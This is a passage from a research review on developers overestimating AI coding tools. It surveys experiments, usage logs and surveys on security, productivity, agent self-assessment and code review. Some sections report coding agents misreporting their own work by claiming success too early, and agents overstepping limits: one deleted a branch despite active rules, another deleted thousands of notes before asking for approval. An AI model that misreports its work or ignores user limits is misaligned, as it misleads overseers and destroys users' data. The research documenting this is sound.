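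*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study to Perry's, though not a direct replication. The researchers hired 44 professional programmers, who each completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told all the programmers that their work would be assessed for security.

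| Result | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs on the harder task | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time on the harder task | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | None | None |
| Programmers who said their code was insecure, both tasks | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

Copilot clearly helped people write working code. It had no measurable effect on whether they recognised that the code was insecure, which most people failed to do even without AI. The drop from eight to three could be due to chance, or it could reflect the programs that didn't work, whose writers had less reason to think they had solved anything. Perry's finding that AI makes programmers more confident in insecure code is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Mousavi and colleagues used a strict standard that nobody met, so they could compare particular mistakes but not the share of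 secure programs.

Programmers often know about security risks that they don't mention when prompting an AI assistant. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even though some had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. In Mousavi's study, only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot.

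Copilot can correct some of its mistakes when asked. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of the Copilot conversations and added a request to review the code and improve its security. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated form of encryption. It corrected only 42% of cases where the code didn't check the server's name, and it missed several problems in the Gmail programs. An interface could make such a request automatically. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested reminders of this kind on 76 freelance developers. The developers had to store passwords with help from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to give insecure advice. According to Bappy and colleagues, security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

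A programmer who asks for a security review and gets back a list of improvements may feel surer of the code than before, even if the most serious flaw remains. Mousavi and colleagues added their requests after the programmers had left, so they couldn't measure any change in the programmers' confidence.

### Marking the code that needs attention

A tool can also show programmers where to look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of doing so on 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to repair each of three flawed pieces of code from Codex. One piece had no marks. In another, the tool marked tokens to which the model had given a low probability. In the third, it marked the code that programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers had identified this code earlier by giving each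 piece to six other programmers and selecting whatever at least four of them changed.

| Result | No marks | Improbable tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tasks that hit the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | Not asked | 2.9 | 3.9 |

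Marking improbable tokens gave no benefit over leaving the code unmarked. Marking likely edits made people faster than marking improbable tokens did, and led them to add less code than when nothing was marked. There is weaker evidence (p = 0.066) that marking likely edits also made people faster than leaving the code unmarked, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

The reason is that the two kinds of mark measure different things. One piece of code was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The likely-edit marks covered only that zero, while the improbable-token marks covered correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". As in ordinary text, a low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue.

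The improbable-token marks also missed real mistakes. In another task, Codex wrote part of its answer in the syntax of a different programming language, but that language's keyword "end" got no mark because it was a likely continuation of what came before.

Programmers seem to have noticed the difference between the two kinds of marks. They changed or deleted 65% of the likely-edit tokens when these were marked, compared with 47% when they were not. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. One participant recalled a mark on every second or third line and said he had ignored them all. A design that marks harmless code may therefore lead people to ignore its useful marks too.

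But the successful marks were close to an answer key, because the researchers built them from repairs to the same three pieces of code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues suggest training a model to do this on records of what programmers change. That seems feasible, though people also edit correct code to suit their taste.

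Good marks can also mislead by suggesting that the rest of the code is fine. Deleting the marked zero in the base 7 program made the program pass every test but fail on one rare input. Three of the nine people who saw the zero marked made this mistake, as did two of the eleven who saw no marks. Those with the mark submitted the faulty program after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without. These groups are far too small to show that marks cause overreliance. The experiment also didn't measure how confident people were that their code was right, so it can't show whether either kind of mark changed their confidence.

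### METR's trial of experienced developers

Speed should be easier to judge than security, since everyone can look at a clock. Yet experienced programmers misjudged it badly in the METR trial mentioned earlier. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects used in the trial. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, and compared the times:

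change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

The published figure also adjusts for how hard the developers expected each task to be. The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
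| Developers' own forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

Even after the trial, the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by 39 percentage points, so they had barely corrected their beliefs through experience. In the earlier model of how beliefs change with use, this corresponds to a k of only about 0.09.

The developers knew fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, and the times in the trial came from their own records. But each developer completed about 15 different tasks and never did the same one twice, so nobody could see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. With so few tasks of such varying length, a 19% difference would have been hard to spot in one's own records.

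With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing on the screen. Some said that using AI took less effort. That may have made the work feel shorter and added to the error, though Becker and colleagues didn't test this.

The misjudgement probably lost developers time. They were allowed to use the AI but didn't have to, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the AI's unreliability and the developers' familiarity with the code. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

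The developers could choose their AI tools, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial did not vary the interface, so it can't show whether the tools' presentation caused the misjudgement. The economists and machine-learning experts, who had only read a description of the trial, were even more optimistic. That suggests much of the optimism came from AI's general reputation.

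### Whether the gap persists

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as a guide to current ones. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the design no longer produced reliable results.

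| Group | Estimated change in time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speedup, but both ranges include no effect. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

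Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The average saving is 16%, but researchers will measure only 5% if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the experiment. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

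Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so the hours they reported for the first task were unreliable. METR plans to try other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. The workers estimated 1.4 to 2 times as much, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. These estimates can't be compared with the trial's time savings, because value and speed are different quantities. If a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard she would otherwise have done without, the dashboard is worth something to her, but probably much less than the time it would have taken to build by hand.

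It is unclear whether developers still overestimate the benefit of AI, or by how much. METR notes that some developers report very large speedups, and that such reports proved unreliable in its first trial. But the measured speedup is now unreliable too, and it errs on the low side, which would make developers who estimate accurately look overoptimistic. Reported savings don't always rise as tools improve. In surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Developers may have become more realistic, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

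### Agents' estimates of their own success

A programmer can read all of a suggestion that is a few lines long, but a coding agent may work for 15 minutes and change several files, and a busy user may read only the short report it writes at the end. Smyth and colleagues found that such reports often leave out work the agent skipped. The reports may also be too optimistic about the work it did.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents' overconfidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. Three models attempted each task. For each attempt, a second agent running on the same model examined the proposed change (the patch) and estimated the chance that it was correct. It could read the code but not run it. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to look for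 bugs before estimating.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models overestimated their success by at least 34 percentage points. Their estimates were also only slightly better than chance, as measured by AUC, at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones. Nearly all of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, whether or not the patch was correct.

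Seeing a finished patch seems to have made the agents' estimates of success worse. The researchers also asked for estimates before any work began, when the agent could see only the task and the existing code. For all three models, these earlier estimates were slightly better at separating successes from failures, though each difference could be due to chance. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the first estimate was 45%, with the comment that the agent might not know which setting to change. The estimate after reviewing a tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues think that plausible code draws attention away from the difficulty of the task, which resembles the effect of fluent text on human readers.

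Telling the agent to find bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 points on average and improved their calibration. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that looked reasonable but failed. When told to find bugs, the agent gave the same patch 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

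Whether the instruction helps a user decide which patches to check depends on the model. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 points), so the instruction only made the agent more pessimistic. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates worked far better, reducing GPT's calibration error to 0.01, but it requires past tasks with known results. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), as they should in a useful review, but with 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically reliable. The bug-finding review also cost 52 cents a task instead of 23.

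Asking several models for a second opinion would not have helped much. Before starting work, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether success was more likely than failure, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A user who trusted their agreement would have been in much the same position as the lawyer in *Noland*, who ran a faulty brief through three more chatbots. With the bug-finding instruction, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. Always predicting failure would still have been more accurate, since most attempts failed.

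Newer models have replaced all three, and the size of the overestimation depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If the tasks had been easier and GPT had completed 75% of them, an average estimate of 73% would have been almost exactly right, though a user would still have no good way to tell which patches had failed. The benchmark also counts a patch as a failure if it doesn't pass every required test, even though a developer might be able to finish it in a few minutes.

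No users took part in this study, so it shows only that an agent's own estimate is a poor basis for trust. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides some evidence about users, who were usually confident in defective solutions that a coding agent had helped them write. However, they saw a set of passed checks rather than a percentage from the agent.

### Showing users the plan and the changes

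An interface can show the user what an agent intends to do or what it has done, instead of asking the agent how well it did, but each view leaves something out.

| What the user sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, before the work starts | A misunderstanding of the request | Whether the agent will follow the plan |
| The agent's closing report | What the agent states it did | Skipped work and unnoticed mistakes |
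| Test results | Whether the tested behaviour works | Anything the tests don't cover |
| A comparison of the code before and after | Every part that changed | Whether the change works |

Most coding agents can now write a plan and wait for approval. This pause is useful because correcting a wrong assumption is easier before the agent has built on it. But the plan is also polished text written by the same model. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a finding by He et al. (2025) that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. It also cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from their plans and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Someone who approves a good plan and then skips the code review may be trusting work that the agent never did.

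Few people seem to read plans closely. Of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them pass. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the code. That can be a reasonable choice, as with the undo button in the earlier cost-benefit table. One of them spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. But another said that reading a section he had skipped would have saved him half an hour. A third had got used to pressing "Enter" at every request for confirmation, so the requests no longer worked as a check for him.

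Felder and colleagues' system, Waypoint, replaces the usual page of text with a structured plan that lists the agent's assumptions and decisions separately. Developers can challenge an assumption, edit one part of the plan or add a condition that the finished work must meet. The agent then revises the plan and shows how it addressed each comment. Sixteen developers tried both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model of the same name).

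With Waypoint, more of the participants' comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. Participants felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan, but they took longer to review it. The shift in their comments is the most encouraging result, and it fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance. The greater readiness to accept the plan is harder to interpret. It is an improvement if the revised plans were better, but the ordinary plans that He and colleagues warn about also have this effect.

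Reviewing the finished code avoids this problem, because comparing two versions of the files does not depend on what the agent reports, but there is a lot of material to review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code reviews took longer after companies adopted agents. A line-by-line comparison shows every edit, but reviewers can still miss that an agent has duplicated a function or connected two parts of a program that should be separate.

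*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a map of the program's structure. Each time an agent changes the program, Rasoi draws its main parts and the connections between them, and colours those that the agent added, modified or removed. Suppose a developer asks for a confirmation email when a customer submits a catering request. If the map shows changes only to the request form and the email service, the agent has probably kept to the task. If it also shows changes to the payment system, the developer can zoom in on that part to see individual functions.

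Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. It helped them see whether changes had stayed within the task, notice unexpected restructuring and understand how the changed parts fitted into the rest of the program. Using real projects made the study more realistic, but the researchers had no list of planted problems, so they could not count what people missed.

Sahni and colleagues conclude that such tools should build developers' confidence in their own evaluation of the code more than their confidence in the agent. This is a good aim if that confidence is accurate. Otherwise, developers will overestimate their own review instead of the tool, and this mistake may be harder to correct because they have done some real checking. Rasoi leaves out minor parts of a program to keep the map readable, so a small but harmful change might not appear on it. The researchers also recommend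 showing the map when developers are evaluating a change instead of keeping it on the screen constantly. That would reduce clutter, but if developers had to open the map themselves, they might do so only when they already suspected a problem, and so miss the unsuspicious changes that the map is best at revealing.

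## What usage logs, code repositories and surveys show

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the tasks and knew which outputs were wrong. In everyday use, people choose their own tasks, check outputs in ways no experimenter would see, and may have used the same tool for years. Records of everyday use can show how often people question, correct or review an AI's output, but they rarely show whether the output was right or what the user believed about it. A lack of recorded checking is therefore only indirect evidence of overestimation.

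### Chats that produce documents, code or apps

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week of January 2026, each with several exchanges. A language model checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as giving an example or questioning Claude's reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", meaning a document, code, an app or similar work. The table shows how much more or less common seven of the behaviours were in these conversations than in the rest.

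| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Asked for refinements | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

When users wanted a finished product, they gave more direction but questioned the result less. This fits the fluency theory, since an app or a formatted document looks complete whether or not its contents are right. Anthropic suggests this explanation and two others. Factual precision may matter less for many of these products, such as a screen layout, than for a legal analysis. Users may also check the products outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

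Users may be checking Claude's work outside the chat, which could explain much of the drop in questioning. Running an app is a form of verification, while asking Claude to explain its reasoning only produces more text from the same model. A user who tests the app instead of asking about it has probably become more careful, but the classifier would record less questioning. This explanation works less well for documents, which users can't test by running them. Anthropic's comparison combines documents and code, so it doesn't show whether users also questioned documents less.

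The largest drop may have a simpler explanation. Users who wanted an artifact had already explained their goals and given examples, so there was probably less missing context to point out.

Users asked for refinements more often when Claude produced an artifact. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinements were 5.6 times as likely as those without them to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, so more questioning would be expected when Claude produced artifacts, but there was less. Users seem to have looked at the artifacts closely enough to want changes, but their requests were more about what the product should be like than whether it was correct.

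The differences are small, and they come from users of one product who were probably more experienced with AI than most people. They fit the laboratory finding that polished output discourages checking, but they would look much the same if users had checked the output elsewhere instead.

### What users correct coding agents about

Logs from coding agents contain more direct evidence of errors, because users often object when an agent does something wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which the user corrected the agent or pushed back. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

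The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 23% of episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, it would describe a feature as finished and the developer would reply that it still didn't work. The 23% comes to about 3,600 misreports, so users challenged a misreport in at most about 18% of sessions.

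The study includes only misreports that users soon caught. The data leave out cases where a user believed a false report and moved on, or noticed the problem and fixed the code without mentioning it. The study therefore confirms that agents overstate their success in real work, as Smyth and colleagues found in tests, but it can't show how often users believe them.

Misreports made up a growing share of the episodes over time, but episodes of all kinds became rarer. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 user messages while the share of misreports rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages. Some of the growth in their share may also come from command-line sessions becoming more common later in the period, since misreports accounted for 27% of episodes in command-line tools and 20% in code editors. Within each type of tool, the rise in their share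 was not statistically reliable.

Users of editors objected more often (13 episodes per 100 messages) than users of command-line tools (5 per 100). This may be because command-line agents made fewer mistakes, but people also tend to give them larger tasks and may watch them less closely. Similarly, a falling rate of complaints could mean that agents have improved or that users are paying less attention.

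In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, largely because users stepped in. Most logs didn't record how the problem ended. In 91% of those that did, the agent corrected itself after the user objected. It did so without prompting in only 3%.

Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions in which users pushed back in 41% of turns and kept only 44% of the agents' code in their final versions. These users didn't accept whatever the agent wrote. The 41% is about eight times the rate Tang and colleagues found for command-line tools, although the two studies share much of their data. One episode can cover several turns, and Tang and colleagues included only clear cases, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many errors users catch.

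### Whether agents made code reviews less thorough

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program. If developers overestimate agents, their reviews might become less careful after agents arrive. Comparing reviews before and after isn't a fair test, because reviewing habits also change for other reasons. A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a group that didn't adopt the tool:

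effect of the tool = (after − before, among adopters) − (after − before, among non-adopters)

Suppose developers who adopt agents go from writing five comments per review to three, while developers without agents go from six to four. Both groups write two fewer comments, so the estimated effect of agents is zero. If the second group had stayed at six, the estimate would have been −2 comments per review. The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted agents.

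Awan (2026) used this method in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* to study 669 developers in 103 repositories where agents had started to submit pull requests. The comparison group was 228 developers from repositories without agent activity. After agents arrived, developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in the comparison repositories, so something that affected both groups is a better explanation than the agents. Researchers who made only a before-and-after comparison would probably have attributed the change to the agents.

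This result covers only the arrival of agents in a repository, so it doesn't rule out an effect from AI in general. Developers in the comparison repositories may have used chatbots or code completion without leaving any trace in the repository. If AI of all kinds made everyone's reviews more permissive, the method would subtract that effect.

The largest effect that Awan did link to agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Measures of testing also improved. Agents can write both descriptions and tests, so developers may not have put in more effort. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, so longer descriptions might have made reviewers more lenient. Awan's study showed no sign that agents had this effect, though it didn't test for it directly.

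*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double its output of pull requests. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues who hadn't started yet or never did. They attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase in output to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred at about the same time for everyone, and its cause is unclear.

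| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled because it also had more active developers. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

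A lack of time may have caused this, although it looks like overreliance. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Reviewers who trusted AI's code too much should have been less strict with it than with other code. But when He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

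The drop in human review also did not increase the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so the share fell. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert data is weak evidence that the unreviewed code was good, because developers revert a change only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo it rather than fix it. A security flaw or a confusing design could stay in the program for years. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6-fold), and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old mistakes or new ones made by AI. But developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

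*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. But the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, which suggests that it came from a few people who submitted many AI-written changes. In one group with especially low review rates, people had reviewed only about half of pull requests even before coding agents were in use.

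*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who owned little of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect newcomers to get more scrutiny, but perhaps they used AI for small, safe tasks, a possibility the study suggests investigating. Review rates can't show whether people trust AI too much unless researchers also know how risky the changes were and how often they were wrong.

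### How developers can distrust AI and still not check it

Surveys measure beliefs directly, and their results seem at first to contradict the idea that users overestimate AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Two thirds complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more developers were using the tools even as trust fell.

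The latest survey asked about trust differently. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers from about 14,300 people:

| View of AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when it is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
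| Not sure, or don't use AI | 1% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers to conclude that 87% of developers have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump could come from the new answer options, because someone who distrusts AI's accuracy could still say she trusts its output when she can easily verify it. Our World in Data also points out that the survey doesn't use a random sample and that its question about AI use changed in 2026.

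The 2026 answers are more useful as a description of when developers trust AI, and the uses developers report mostly match those answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. They use AI mainly to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and much less to deploy or run live systems (20%). This is sensible, because mistakes are easier to spot in familiar code and do more damage in a live system.

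People who are careful about one kind of output may be less careful about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. These actions, such as running commands and reading files, can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any sign in the finished code.

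The 61% may overstate the problem, because approving one type of action without close review is enough for a developer to count, and some actions are harmless, such as reading ordinary files. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and face more requests for approval. Wu and colleagues also cite records from Claude Code in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each request in advance to watching for trouble.

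The cost-benefit formula from earlier explains how developers can distrust an agent and still not check its work. Suppose a developer thinks 15% of an agent's small changes are wrong, enough for her to say in a survey that she distrusts it. A wrong change usually takes up 20 minutes of her time, and reading a change closely takes ten minutes and reveals two thirds of the errors. Checking then saves her an average of 0.15 × 2/3 × 20 = 2 minutes, less than the ten it takes, so it isn't worthwhile. If the change affects payments and an error would take up ten hours, checking saves an average of 60 minutes, so she should do it even though her opinion of the agent is the same.

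Several things can make it harder to check an agent's work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that agents' solutions to benchmark tasks are consistently longer than the reference solutions. They also argue that tests written by the same agent are not independent evidence, because the user then has to check that the tests capture what she wanted. When the workload doubles, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, each minute spent on one review also takes time from another.

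People may also believe that they check more than they do. For example, in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 82% said that developers at their organisation manually review most or all AI-written code before it becomes part of the program. But only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as code written by people. Most (58%) said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

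"Manual review" can therefore mean very little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, but on most of these they only clicked "approve". The LeadDev figures also need caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from a finding that human reviewers can't keep up. Records from the company with doubled output are consistent with that finding, but the exact percentages may depend on how the questions were worded.

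*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart. Most felt that they spent less time on most tasks, especially writing code. Overall, they reported that the balance of their work had shifted modestly towards verification. These are impressions, however, and developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster.

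*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 survey responses in which researchers, mostly at US universities, described a recent programming task for which they had used AI. Each explained how they had decided the output was acceptable. Just over half said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

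Running code is a reasonable check when the right result is obvious, such as a chart with the correct labels. But scientists often write code to find out something they don't know, so a wrong result may look as plausible as a right one.

Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this confidence and the checks people reported. The confidence was more closely related to how much people trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task without it. Someone who trusts the tool may therefore feel that she has checked its code well, even if she only ran it once. In terms of the formula, she would overestimate the share of errors that her checks find.

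This evidence is limited too, because people wrote from memory and probably left out some checks, and nobody tested whether their code was correct. Some may have been right to feel confident after a simple check because the task was simple. Still, the evidence suggests that asking users whether they verify AI output, as Warren and colleagues did in their survey of chatbot users, reveals little about how well they verify it.

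### What users expected before an incident

Users can also overestimate how much control they have over an agent. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined 30 episodes from public complaints about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from Google. In each one, the agent or its controls behaved in a way the user hadn't expected. Users had based their expectations on documentation, on-screen labels, settings they had chosen, written instructions, or the agent's earlier behaviour.

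| What the user relied on | What the user expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The tool listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands | The agent could not delete a branch (a separate line of work on the code) | It deleted one twice, because the tool did not apply the rules to those commands |
| A documented feature let users put safety rules in a project folder | The rules would cover all work in that folder | They loaded only when the agent opened a file in one particular way |
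| The user told the agent to delete only old notes and to show a list first | The agent would wait for approval | It deleted thousands of current notes |

The user in the first row had checked whether the rules were active, and the screen stated that they were, so the overestimate didn't come from carelessness. Only three of the 30 cases were like this. In 17, the control worked as its developers had built it, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. An interface can lead users to overestimate a control without making a false claim, because a written request and a technical block may look equally firm even though the agent can ignore the request.

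The same feature can also make users too cautious. If people can't tell which limits are firm, some will rely on weak ones, while others will approve every step by hand even though a setting would have protected them. Only the first group would show up in complaints about damage.

These reports cannot show how often controls fail or how often users misunderstand them. Yan started with 1,161 complaints, made decisions on only 106, and picked cases detailed enough to reconstruct. The last batch read still contained new kinds of failure. The data leave out people who never noticed a problem or who fixed it without complaining. They also leave out the sessions in which the same controls worked, which would have to be counted to calculate a failure rate.

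## Design guidelines compared with the evidence

Users base their expectations on what a product presents to them, so one remedy is to give designers guidelines on what it should disclose. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* contains 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. The first two are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it.

### Advice from Microsoft and from researchers

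The second guideline, Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021), asks designers to help users understand how often a system makes mistakes. A fitness tracker, for example, may miss steps on stairs and count steps while its wearer sits on a swing. The guideline warns against too little trust as well as too much, and suggests four design patterns:

- wording that is only as precise as the system's performance justifies
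- numbers that follow the same rule
- information about the system's performance
- alerts when performance is low

Of these, only the alerts can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

Nushi, Amershi and colleagues explain in *How to build effective human-AI interaction* why changing the interface is rarely enough to follow this advice. In their example, an assistant can answer questions about history, but its own engineers may not know whether it can also answer questions about geography. A single score hides such differences in ability, as in the earlier example of a benchmark made up mostly of short tasks.

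Nushi and colleagues also recommend choosing models whose mistakes people can predict. Suppose two models each misread ten invoices in 100. The first fails on the ten handwritten ones, while the second fails on ten that have nothing in common. A user who reads ten invoices herself can avoid all of the first model's errors by taking the handwritten ones, but only about one of the second model's. Nushi and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which people and a model made better decisions together when people could anticipate where the model would fail. This advice fits the finding by Vafa and colleagues that people generalise from one answer to the next, because such guesses are more accurate when a model's errors follow a simple pattern.

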